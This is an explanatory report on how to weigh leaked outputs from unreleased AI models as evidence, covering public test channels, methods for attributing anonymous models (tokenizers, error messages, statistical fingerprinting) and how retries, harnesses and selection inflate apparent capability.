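# How to weigh leaked and unverified AI outputs as evidence of unreleased capability

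## How outputs from unreleased models reach the public

AI companies usually test a new model for weeks or months before they release it, and in that time people post text, drawings and games online that they say the model made. In October 2025, for example, people shared detailed drawings of an Xbox controller as the work of Gemini 3, a Google model that users could not yet select. They had asked for a picture in Google AI Studio, the company's site for developers, received two answers side by side, and concluded that one came from the new model. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November and announced it in Logan Kilpatrick's *Start building with Gemini 3* (2025).

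In this report, an unreleased model is one that its developer has trained but not yet offered to the public under its own name. People who forecast AI progress care about outputs from such models because they may show what the next model can do before anyone can test it properly. They may also show very little. The person who posts an output often leaves out the prompt and the logs, and sometimes doesn't know for certain which model produced it.

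The controller was an SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), an image format in which text describes the shapes. For example, one line might give the center, radius and color of a circle. A language model that can only write text can therefore draw by writing SVG code, which a web browser turns into a picture. In *Gemini 3.0 AI Model Accessible Through Google AI Studio A/B Testing*, Rick Lamers used SVG drawing as a stand-in for a model's general quality, reasoning that evaluating models is hard and a drawing is quick to judge. Lamers took the idea from the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle.

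Game clones serve the same purpose. A game clone is a playable imitation of a known game that a model has written as code. A viewer can tell within seconds whether it runs and looks like the original. Judging whether it plays like the original takes longer, and a short video isn't enough.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model during development. A developer may test several at once and release one of them, or none. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, lets it run and check its own work, and may coordinate several copies. A model that can write a game in a single reply may produce a much better one when the same model is in a harness that runs the game, finds the bugs and sends the code back for forty rounds of repair. People often label their posts "one-shot", meaning that they typed one prompt and gave no further instructions. The output may still have gone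 through those forty rounds, and any number of other attempts may have been discarded.

### The channels

The best-documented channel is the blind comparison site, such as Arena (formerly LMArena), where a visitor types a prompt and votes between answers from two models whose names are hidden. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena adds an unreleased model under an anonymous label and collects votes until the rating settles (at least 1,000 votes, typically more) or the developer withdraws the model. Arena then sends the results privately to the developer and takes the model down.

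Visitors to Arena can choose their own prompt, read the complete answer, and compare it with a second one. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, so an unreleased model always appears next to a released one. This provides a rough control that most other channels lack. But visitors can't select the unreleased model, so they have to keep submitting prompts until it appears, and its label may not reveal who built it. In 2024, a model labeled gpt2-chatbot set off public speculation about its developer.

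When a company runs side-by-side tests inside its own product, users know whose models they are seeing but not what is being compared. It might be a new model against an old one, two checkpoints, or one model with two settings. Sometimes users see only one answer. On 13 November 2025, AndroidSage's *Possible Gemini 3 Rollout* (2025) described users who believed that Google had already put a new model into Canvas, a workspace in the Gemini mobile app, while the label still read Gemini 2.5 Pro and the desktop site still ran the old model. They relied on the quality of the answers, which they thought were too good for 2.5 Pro. This is a reasonable guess, but citing the same answers as proof of how good the new model is comes close to circular reasoning.

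Companies also don't release everything they test on users. In February 2026, longform.social published an article about another Gemini checkpoint that users had also spotted on Arena. The article included a newly generated Xbox controller and the words "one shot". Several checkpoints were circulating, and Google had previously tested some that it never launched, so the article left open whether this one was an update, a step toward a version 3.5 or a trial.

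A stealth model gives outsiders more control. The developer offers the model publicly on a platform for programmers, under a code name and without identifying itself, as happened with Hunter Alpha in 2026. Programmers can send the model the same prompt a hundred times, measure how fast it answers, and run it in their own harness. A stealth model on an open platform is unreleased in the sense used here, but it would not meet Arena's definition, which counts a model as unreleased only if its weights are not open and no public service or programming interface offers it.

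Developers also give early access to chosen customers and evaluators. When Anthropic confirmed in March 2026 that it was testing a new model, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, that working with a small group of early customers was "standard practice across the industry". Such access can start long before release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, according to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, who also warns that the checkpoint given to testers may differ meaningfully from the public one. Some models are available only to selected organizations for a while, and GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports several such releases in the first five months of 2026. Testers know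 which company's model they are using and can try it at length, while everyone else sees only what testers are free to share and choose to share.

The last two channels, web pages and usage records, sometimes reveal a model's name before launch but none of its outputs. Such a name shows that the company is preparing a product, and perhaps that a launch is close. TestingCatalog's *Gemini 3.0 Pro upgrade notice appears as Google nears public release* went further and took an upgrade notice on Google's site as a sign that the model had met Google's quality thresholds in testing. The notice isn't enough evidence for that, since a company can prepare one before it finishes testing.

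Leaked documents are more informative. Anthropic's draft blog post about Claude Mythos, which the company left publicly readable by mistake in March 2026, described the model as scoring "dramatically higher" than its predecessor in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed the model's existence the same day. That is about as good as evidence gets for attribution (establishing which model is at issue). But a draft announcement is marketing copy, and readers can't check its claims by rerunning a prompt.

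### Why developers test in public

The most obvious reason for developers to test unreleased models on Arena is feedback. Arena shares conversation data from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models, and it makes money partly by selling evaluations to AI labs. A company can't easily reproduce in-house the votes of thousands of strangers using their own prompts.

A good Arena ranking on launch day is also valuable to developers. Arena's current policy lets model providers "test an unreleased model with the model's name anonymized." Willison (2024) quotes a nearly identical rule from April 2024, when the site belonged to a research group called LMSYS. Arena also lets developers "test multiple variants of their models" before making them public. Both rules appeared in nearly the same words in the 30 April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven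 LLM Evaluation*. Since then, Arena has tightened admission to the leaderboard by requiring models to be available worldwide.

Arena's policy of letting developers test variants has long been disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, concluded that an undisclosed policy let a few preferred developers test many variants privately and release only the best-performing checkpoint. Arena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that in 2025 it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere, a smaller lab, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Although they disagree about fairness, both sides agree that a developer may have several versions of a model on the site and may never release most of them, which matters when assessing a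 leaked drawing.

Meta's Llama 4 shows how much a tested model can differ from the released one. The variant that Meta entered in spring 2025 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Arena thought that Meta should have made this clearer and promised stricter rules. A developer that wants its score on the leaderboard before the official release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The steps for purely anonymous tests do not include this confirmation. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks the old score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

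Publicity is another route. On 25 October 2025, when alleged Gemini 3 games were already circulating, Kilpatrick posted that by the end of the year everyone would be able to "vibe code" video games (describe a game in plain words and let an AI write it). BGR's *Coding Video Games With A Prompt?* treated the post as a teaser for the new model. It's hard to know how much of this publicity companies plan, but a company has little reason to correct the details when its next product is getting free, flattering attention.

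### The gap between internal and public models

Forecasters accept such messy evidence because the public record is out of date. Outsiders can properly test only models that are available to them, and the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell.

Companies now publish some results from unreleased models themselves. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and its models' scores on a general capability index in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), highlighted three points at the end of the charts, from August, September and November 2026, that represent unreleased internal models. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. OpenAI's own loss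 curve, published two weeks earlier, also ends with an unreleased model from November.

The most direct estimate of the gap between public and internal models comes from Brinton's November 2026 blog post, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*. Brinton used a chart of Anthropic's models by METR, an independent evaluator, to compare the best public and internal models on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 after adjusting for a period when the company had withdrawn its public model Fable. The estimate covers only one company over seven months, and converting index points to months requires an assumption about how fast the index rises. If anything, the figure is probably too low, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could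 use it, and a few people will have had it earlier.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen because, as progress speeds up, the same delay in months covers a bigger difference in ability. The delay may also grow, because a release takes safeguards, legal work and extra training that a company doesn't need for its own research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer thought that labs would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth thought that labs would deploy them publicly. The interviewees also saw pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting.

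Leaked outputs often don't show what is on the other side of this gap. Blind comparisons, side-by-side tests and stealth models mostly involve models a developer is thinking of selling, and its strongest internal model may not be among them. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its top product and that it had no plans to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). One of the interviewed researchers expected labs to go further, keeping the large model and selling only cheaper ones trained from it. So an impressive leak, if the attribution holds, shows that the developer can do at least that much, but a disappointing one doesn't show that it has nothing stronger.

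Outsiders learn about capabilities beyond those of public models mainly through testimony. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who spoke of unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones. With a few exceptions, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with an unreleased Claude, readers have no output to check. Even invited inspectors can share only part of what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also describes the very best unreleased models as especially difficult to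 assess.

### Six questions

A drawing that anyone can open and inspect therefore has some value as evidence, despite its faults. How much depends on the answers to six questions, which apply to the Xbox controller and to any other output that reaches the public this way.

1. Is it really a model's output? A person could have drawn the controller, or tidied up a model's attempt.
2. Which model's? A side-by-side test in AI Studio points to Google, but not to a particular checkpoint.
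3. How did people make it and select it? The prompt matters here, and so do the harness and the number of worse controllers that nobody posted.
4. Could the model have copied it from its training data? Game controllers are a common subject for icons, and many icons are SVG files.
5. Does it beat the public baseline, meaning what the best released models produce from the same prompt under the same conditions? A drawing can look astonishing to someone who last tried this a year ago.
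6. Does it tell us anything about other tasks? People were waiting for Gemini 3 mostly because they expected it to be better at coding, and a handsome controller is at best indirect evidence that a model can find a bug in a large program.

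## Establishing which model made the output

An attribution can name a company, a family of related models, a single model or one checkpoint. Evidence that identifies the company often doesn't identify anything more specific, as with the Xbox controller. Other leaks come with a code name, or with only the poster's claim about their source.

### Self-description, cutoff dates and style

A model's answer when asked who made it is weak evidence, though many people start with that question. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (26.8%) claimed a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, also found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Text by and about the famous chatbots is all over the web, and a model from a smaller company can pick up their names from it. A claim to be ChatGPT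 is therefore weaker evidence than a claim to be an obscure model.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, seem to be better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though none gave its exact name. But a developer who wants to stay anonymous can use the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) to give the model a false name or tell it not to identify itself.

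The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. The cutoff date a model gives may come from its system prompt or be a guess. Questions about dated events give a better estimate. Even a correct cutoff rarely identifies one company, because several may train on data that ends in the same month.

A resemblance in style is harder to fake than either of these. It's also easy to misread, as happened in March 2026.

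### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to models from many companies, with no developer named. OpenRouter's listing, *Hunter Alpha* (2026), advertised a trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and a context window of a million tokens. The context window is how much text a model can handle at once, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Similar figures had been circulating for DeepSeek V4, the Chinese company DeepSeek's next model, which Chinese media expected as early as April.

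Reuters then tried the model, which described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as its cutoff, the same month that DeepSeek's chatbot gave (Baptista, 2026, *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*). When Reuters asked who had created it, the model replied that it knew only its name, parameter scale and context window length.

Two engineers who had analyzed Hunter Alpha disagreed about its origin. Daniel Dewhurst thought the way it reasoned was probably the strongest sign that it came from DeepSeek, because "reasoning style is hard to disguise". Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, thought it probably wasn't DeepSeek V4, because its token-related behavior and apparent architecture differed from those of DeepSeek's existing models. By then users had put more than 160 billion tokens through the model without establishing who built it.

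On 18 March, the smartphone and car maker Xiaomi announced its new model, MiMo-V2-Pro, and described Hunter Alpha as "an early internal test build" of it.

The clues were true but misled people because each one fitted several companies. MiMo-V2-Pro is a Chinese model with more than a trillion parameters and a million-token context window. The specifications were especially weak evidence, because people were comparing an anonymous advertisement with rumors about a model that nobody outside DeepSeek could check. The shared cutoff added little, since it came from two chatbots' descriptions of themselves.

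The reasoning style may have a more specific explanation. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, used to work at DeepSeek and, The Standard reported, saw its R1 reasoning model being built. Researchers take their methods with them when they change jobs. A company can also train its model on reasoning written by another company's model. Either could produce a resemblance, but there is no public evidence that either did here.

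People were waiting for DeepSeek V4, so they checked whether Hunter Alpha looked like it, and it did. But matching specifications only show that a model is a possible source. Ozkul looked for technical traits that Hunter Alpha should have shared with DeepSeek's earlier models if DeepSeek had made it, and found mismatches, which can rule out a candidate.

### System prompts, tokenizers and error messages

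A leaked system prompt has weaknesses similar to those of a chatbot's description of itself, though it looks more official. In April 2024 the anonymous gpt2-chatbot appeared on Arena. Willison (2024), in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, reproduced what seemed to be its system prompt, which named ChatGPT, the GPT-4 architecture and a cutoff of November 2023. Willison warned that a system prompt needn't be truthful. A developer can write anything there, and a model can make up a prompt when a user asks to see it.

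The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* mentioned clues that the model used OpenAI's tokenizer, and Willison also guessed that it was some kind of GPT-4.5 preview. The model disappeared from the site within days, as Gizmodo reported, and came back under a slightly different name. Then a rate-limit error, which a server returns when it gets too many requests, exposed details of OpenAI's underlying platform. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, treated the model's origin as settled.

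An error message like this is strong evidence because it comes from the software that runs the model rather than from the model itself, but it identifies only the platform. OpenAI released the model in mid-May 2024 as GPT-4o, so the people who had guessed GPT-4.5 had identified the right company but not the right product. The cutoff was also wrong, since MSPoweruser's *OpenAI’s new GPT-4o model beats Gemini and Claude to set new benchmarks* gave October 2023 for the released model. A screenshot of an error message is as easy to forge as any other, so it is much stronger evidence once other people have triggered the same error themselves.

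Tokenizers can provide evidence even before an error happens to reveal the model. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and developers tend to keep the same one for a long time. Platforms usually report how many tokens each message used. An analyst can send "hello", then "hello elephant", and subtract the first count from the second to learn how many tokens "elephant" takes. Any hidden instructions add the same amount to both counts and cancel out. The analyst then runs the same words through public tokenizers and looks for a match.

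In February 2026, another anonymous model, Pony Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, davedean (2026) tested it with 17 text strings. Its token counts matched those of the tokenizer for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on 16 of them. Three tokenizers from other companies still matched on 10 or 11, because most tokenizers split ordinary English similarly. The informative strings were unusual ones, such as a 15-digit number and a control marker that GLM models use. The one mismatch was a row of emoji, which davedean took as a sign of a newer version. That's plausible, but analysts should be careful about counting both matches and mismatches as support for a theory.

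Zhipu soon confirmed that Pony Alpha belonged to its GLM-5 system. Token counts alone couldn't have identified the version, since they show only the tokenizer's family. davedean narrowed GLM to GLM-5 because they knew Zhipu was about to launch it. A month later, people again reasoned from launch schedules and attributed Hunter Alpha to the wrong company.

By August 2026, efforts to identify anonymous models had become quite thorough. Ox Alpha, another anonymous model, had reached the top of OpenRouter's charts, and its system prompt told it to reveal nothing about its origin. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, the research firm CTGT found that its token counts matched the current GLM tokenizer on all 11 probes. Its limit on temperature, which controls how random the answers are, ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. It also returned the same distinctive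 error message as GLM models on Zhipu's servers. Zhipu confirmed the attribution two days after CTGT published it.

Clues from the model's architecture would have been less helpful. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and describes a design that borrows from both DeepSeek and Kimi, a model family from another Chinese company.

Confirmation by the developer is the best evidence, though it may cover less than people assume. Xiaomi confirmed that Hunter Alpha was an early build of MiMo-V2-Pro and said that another week of work had significantly improved the model. Outputs from Hunter Alpha are therefore evidence about that build, and the later MiMo-V2-Pro may behave differently. Xiaomi also did not confirm that Hunter Alpha made any particular game or drawing posted as its work.

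### Fingerprinting

Fingerprinting replaces these scattered clues with a measurement. It works because language models are bad at being random, and each deviates from randomness differently. Bruckner (2026) tested this on 165 models in *One Token Is Enough*. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose short questions that have one-word answers, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Bruckner used ten tasks in four languages, which makes 40 combinations.
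2. Ask each question many times, as a fresh request each time. Bruckner asked 30 times, or 15 for expensive models.
3. Record how often each answer comes up. Qwen3-Max picked 42 every single time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53.
4. Measure how far this distribution is from the distributions of known models, and average the result over all the questions.

For the last step, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the distributions are P and Q and their average is M, the divergence is ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) is the sum over all answers of P × log₂(P/M). For example, if one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31.

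When Bruckner split one model's answers to a question into two halves, the median divergence between the halves was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between halves from different models. So the fingerprints are real, and the whole survey of about 326,000 answers cost less than $35.

Bruckner then predicted each model's family from its nearest neighbor among the other models. The prediction was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

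Checking a claimed identity worked better. If a company says that its service runs a certain model, an analyst can compare the service's answers with a trusted sample from that model and accept the claim if the distance between them is below some threshold. With a loose threshold, the analyst accepts more false claims, and with a strict one, rejects more true ones. Bruckner got the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common, down to 7.3%. That is good enough for a first check on a single claim, but the method is much less useful for identifying an unknown model among many, because a model compared with each of the 164 others would wrongly match about 12 of them.

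*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) did much better at identifying the exact model. Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions, such as "Name a smell", eight times each, and used the answers to build a reference profile for each model. The method matches an unknown model to the profile that makes its answers most likely. Each answer adds log[(n + 0.1)/(N + 0.1V)] to a candidate's score, where n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer in N samples, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one.

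Rare answers provide most of the evidence. Suppose one candidate said "petrichor" in six of eight samples, another never did, and V is 20. The fractions are then 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" favors the first candidate by 61 to 1. With 40 answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Much of the improvement came from the scoring. In a direct comparison on a subset of the questions, Parikh's method reached 92% and the Jensen–Shannon distance reached 65%.

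The method also worked outside the original data, identifying all ten models that Parikh queried under code names through a second hosting company. Adding a one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

Parikh then tested 96 services on OpenRouter, and 92 of them matched the model they advertised. One that didn't was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and the provider billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly Gemma 4's counts. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official release and didn't address the token counts. Self-description was useful evidence in this case because it contradicted the label and agreed with two independent measurements.

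The fingerprint of a service advertising Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2, but so did those of other copies of K2.5 once Parikh turned off their reasoning. Two different fingerprints in a side-by-side test may therefore come from the same model run with different settings.

### What fingerprinting can't do

All of Parikh's percentages come from closed sets, in which the correct answer is always a model that the researcher has already sampled. Nobody outside the company that built a new model has a reference sample of it, so Parikh's method would attribute the model's output to its closest sampled relative. Parikh hasn't tested a rule for rejecting all the candidates. FLIPS, another method that Parikh cites, reports 90% accuracy in a test that allows for unknown models, but recognizing a model as unknown doesn't reveal who built it.

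The realistic goal is to name the model's family, and Bruckner's success at this varied widely. Every model the method assigned to GLM was a GLM model, but only 46% of those it assigned to DeepSeek and 43% of those it assigned to Gemini were correct. It also assigned MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a later Xiaomi model, to Alibaba's Qwen family. Fingerprinting Hunter Alpha this way might have replaced one wrong company with another.

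Model families are also harder to tell apart when one company builds on another's model or trains on its outputs. Nvidia made one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet Bruckner found that its answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model. Heavy later training had apparently erased the resemblance to Llama. Conversely, the company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's answers are so close to those of a Qwen model that Bruckner couldn't tell them apart. Parikh found the same similarity and cautioned that it doesn't prove that one model came from the other. A tokenizer may not identify the company either, since a company that starts from someone else's open model will usually keep its tokenizer.

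The method doesn't suit some new models. Bruckner had to leave out models whose reasoning users can't switch off, because reasoning before answering can change the answer. Ox Alpha was one such model.

The biggest obstacle is access, since a visitor to Arena may meet a given anonymous model only once. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution, which is to ask the model for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single reply. From one such reply, the method picked the right model out of 51 in 92.7% of cases. It also chooses from a closed set, so it could show that an anonymous model closely resembles a known one, but it couldn't name a new one.

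People who only see a leak afterwards can't question the model, but if the leak includes a long text, they can still look for habits in the writing. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier on ordinary answers from eight models, each from a different family. The classifier used formatting, grammar, word choice and meaning together, and identified the right model 81% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. When they had another model paraphrase the answers and then stripped out the formatting and punctuation, accuracy fell to 56%. With only 50 words of this altered text, it was between 22% and 27%.

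The task mattered just as much. The classifier was right 95% of the time on arguments and advice but only 36% of the time on rewriting, where the prompt fixes most of the content. A request to clone a known game also fixes much of the content, so the code may show less of the model's usual style than an essay would. Modarres and colleagues didn't study games or SVG files, so their figures don't directly apply to them.

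Closely related models were harder to separate. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, where guessing gives 50%. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher", were easier to tell from their teachers, with accuracy from 75% to almost 100%, but this only helps someone who already has samples from both. Modarres and colleagues also adapted a Llama model to new tasks in small steps, and the models from most neighboring steps were almost impossible to tell apart. Two successive checkpoints of an unreleased model could be just as hard to distinguish.

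### When only a video exists

A video of a game contains almost none of this evidence. It shows what the code does when it runs, but two quite different programs can look the same on screen. None of the methods above can identify a model from a video.

The video may show a model's name in a menu, or a code name beside the answer. This is some evidence, but anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before they start recording. Labels can also be wrong without anyone faking them, as users suspected of the Gemini label in Canvas.

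An analyst can at least check whether the poster's story is possible. If the poster says the game came from Arena, other visitors should have seen the same code name around the same date. If several people who don't know each other got similar games from that code name, a hoax is much less likely. These reports only connect the game to the code name, though. The analyst still needs the other clues to connect the code name to a company, a step that a whole community got wrong with Hunter Alpha.

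It's also worth asking the poster for the game's source code, which a text classifier could analyze, though with the weaknesses already described. If the poster still has access to the model, the analyst can ask for its answer to a new prompt of the analyst's choosing, or for a list of 294 numbers. A good answer shows that the poster can reach some capable model. The analyst might then learn from the numbers that the model is already publicly available.

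If the poster won't provide any of this, the analyst can still conclude that if the game came from the model the poster names, that model can produce a game that looks like this, perhaps with a lot of help. How likely that condition is depends on what the poster claims. It may be quite probable that the game came from a Google model when the recording shows a Google product and other users report the same thing, but the claim that it came from the checkpoint Google is about to release needs evidence that a video can't supply.

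## Establishing how the output was made and selected

Even if a game did come from the model the poster names, it still matters how much work went into it. One model might write the game in a single reply, while another might need three days, six copies of itself and a person to discard the failures.

### What "one-shot" leaves out

A one-shot game can take a model thirty seconds or several hours. Willison describes a the longer kind in *30 posts tagged “game-design”*. In October 2026, a two-sentence prompt in the ordinary Claude phone app produced Tree Appreciator, a game about spotting the differences between two trees, after Claude Opus 5.5 had worked on it for 3 hours and 7 minutes.

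To compare an output with what another model can do, an analyst needs to know:

- the exact prompt, since "make a shooter" leaves the design to the model and a ten-page specification doesn't
- the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers
- the harness, and the tools in it
- how many agents (copies of the model, each with its own task) worked on the output
- how long they took
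- what the work cost, or how many tokens it used
- what the person supplied, such as images, sounds, code or access to another model
- what people changed afterwards, by editing the code or by sending more prompts
- how many other attempts they threw away

The harness can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's official score as 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve and models find hard. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, then reported 99.95% for the same model in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The two tests were run separately, so different puzzles may explain part of the gap, but probably not all 70 points. The reasoning setting made much less difference on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles, where ARC Prize measured 88.3% at the High setting and 90.4% at Max, though there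 wasn't much room left to improve.

### Neon Palms

In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 built Neon Palms, a 3D city players can drive around and explore. The project started from a game-making benchmark. A video shows the real program running, and a viewer might easily assume that the model wrote the whole city in one go.

爱范儿's *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports from public records that the work actually lasted from 26 to 28 September. Agents worked in eleven rounds and ran 69 times, with up to six running at once. They processed about 4.07 billion tokens, which would have cost roughly $1,512 at list prices. The video also showed a later version of the game, with small visual fixes and a showcase mode.

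The token count overstates the effort. The agents wrote only about 3.2 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the total. Nearly all the rest was cached context, which is text the harness sends back to the model at each step so it can continue. Developers charge much less for this text, so the cost of about $22 per run is a better guide.

The 69 runs seem to have been stages of one project, in which each round could build on the one before, rather than 69 separate attempts of which one happened to work. Improving a game through repeated repair does take ability, since many models would get stuck or break the game while trying to fix it. But that ability is different from writing a city in a single reply, and a fair comparison would give a rival model the same harness and the same $1,512.

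Neon Palms came from a known model, and there is a record of how it was made. If the same video had leaked from an unreleased model without that record, viewers could not have told whether its quality came from a much better model or a much bigger budget.

### Claude of Duty and Raccoon Heist

Some people publish much more, as Matt Shumer did in the summer of 2026 when he posted Claude of Duty, a shooter in the style of Call of Duty, with its prompt and source code. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI*, included it in a round-up of games each generated from a single prompt, and quoted Shumer's statement that "not a single external asset was used". According to 爱范儿, Claude Opus 5 coordinated several agents, which wrote about 55,000 lines of code.

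These descriptions are compatible, because a single prompt can start a team of agents that can draw every texture in code. The size of the program gives a rough lower limit on the work. At around ten tokens a line, 55,000 lines come to about half a million tokens, even if the agents never rewrote anything. A viewer can't make this estimate from the video alone, which is another reason to ask for the code.

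But source code doesn't show how many earlier games the poster abandoned. Kobsik notes that all such demonstrations have "no control over how many attempts each model gets". Shumer published the prompt, so other people can at least run it and see how often it works.

The fullest record is for a less spectacular browser game about thieving raccoons. *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), published on 5 August 2026, provides the complete prompt, the two pictures that went with it, the code and the session transcript. The transcript shows that "one-shot" here included the model testing and fixing its own work. Claude Fable 5 wrote a first version, opened it in a browser, took screenshots and found that the raccoon was invisible on narrow screens. It fixed that, then found and fixed two more bugs, one of which had made a button impossible to press.

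Willison had also given the model access to gpt-image-2, an OpenAI image generator, which made the title picture and the textures for the ground and walls. Someone who saw only a video and admired the artwork would have wrongly credited it to Anthropic's model.

Two days later Willison gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode, which makes heavy use of sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts). In *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, Willison (2026) judged the result a much better game. It had one obvious bug, a giant black eyeball floating over each raccoon's head, which the agents had missed even though they looked at screenshots. Willison asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them, then typed "Fix it", and published both the broken and repaired versions.

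The record of this session allows a direct comparison with Neon Palms.

| | Neon Palms | Moonlight & Mayhem |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
| Time | 26 to 28 September | 52 minutes |
| Work | 69 runs in eleven rounds | one session |
| Tokens processed | about 4.07 billion | about 33 million |
| Tokens written | about 3.2 million | 148,000 |
| Cost at list prices | about $1,512 | $23.28 |
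| Later changes | small visual fixes, showcase mode | two short prompts to fix one bug |

Willison's whole session cost about as much as one of the 69 runs behind Neon Palms, yet people could truthfully describe both his game and Neon Palms as written by an AI.

Even with records this good, the two raccoon games don't show which model is better. Willison ran the prompt once on each model, in different harnesses, and only one run used a mode built around sub-agents. A second attempt with Fable 5 might have been better or worse by an unknown amount.

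### How much luck can do

The effect of discarded attempts is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a single attempt produces something worth posting. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one good result. People who see only that result will think the model is far more reliable than it is.

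Most outputs vary in quality rather than simply succeeding or failing. If quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of n attempts lies above the average by a predictable number of standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individual attempts typically vary.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, if p = 5% | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
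|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.2 |

Suppose a model's drawings score 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten will score about 65, which only about 6% of single drawings would beat. Suppose a second model averages 60. If one person posts the second model's first drawing and another posts the weaker model's best of ten, the weaker model's drawing will score higher about two times in three.

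The gains from extra attempts also shrink quickly. Going from one attempt to ten adds 1.5 standard deviations, and going from ten to a hundred adds only one more. So it matters little whether a poster tried 50 times or 100, but a good deal more whether they tried once or ten times.

The formula for one user's retries also applies when many users try once each. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a stunning game, and a thousand people ask it for one. The chance that at least one of them gets a stunning game is 63%. That person can truthfully post it with the words "first try, no edits", while the others post nothing or post something that nobody shares.

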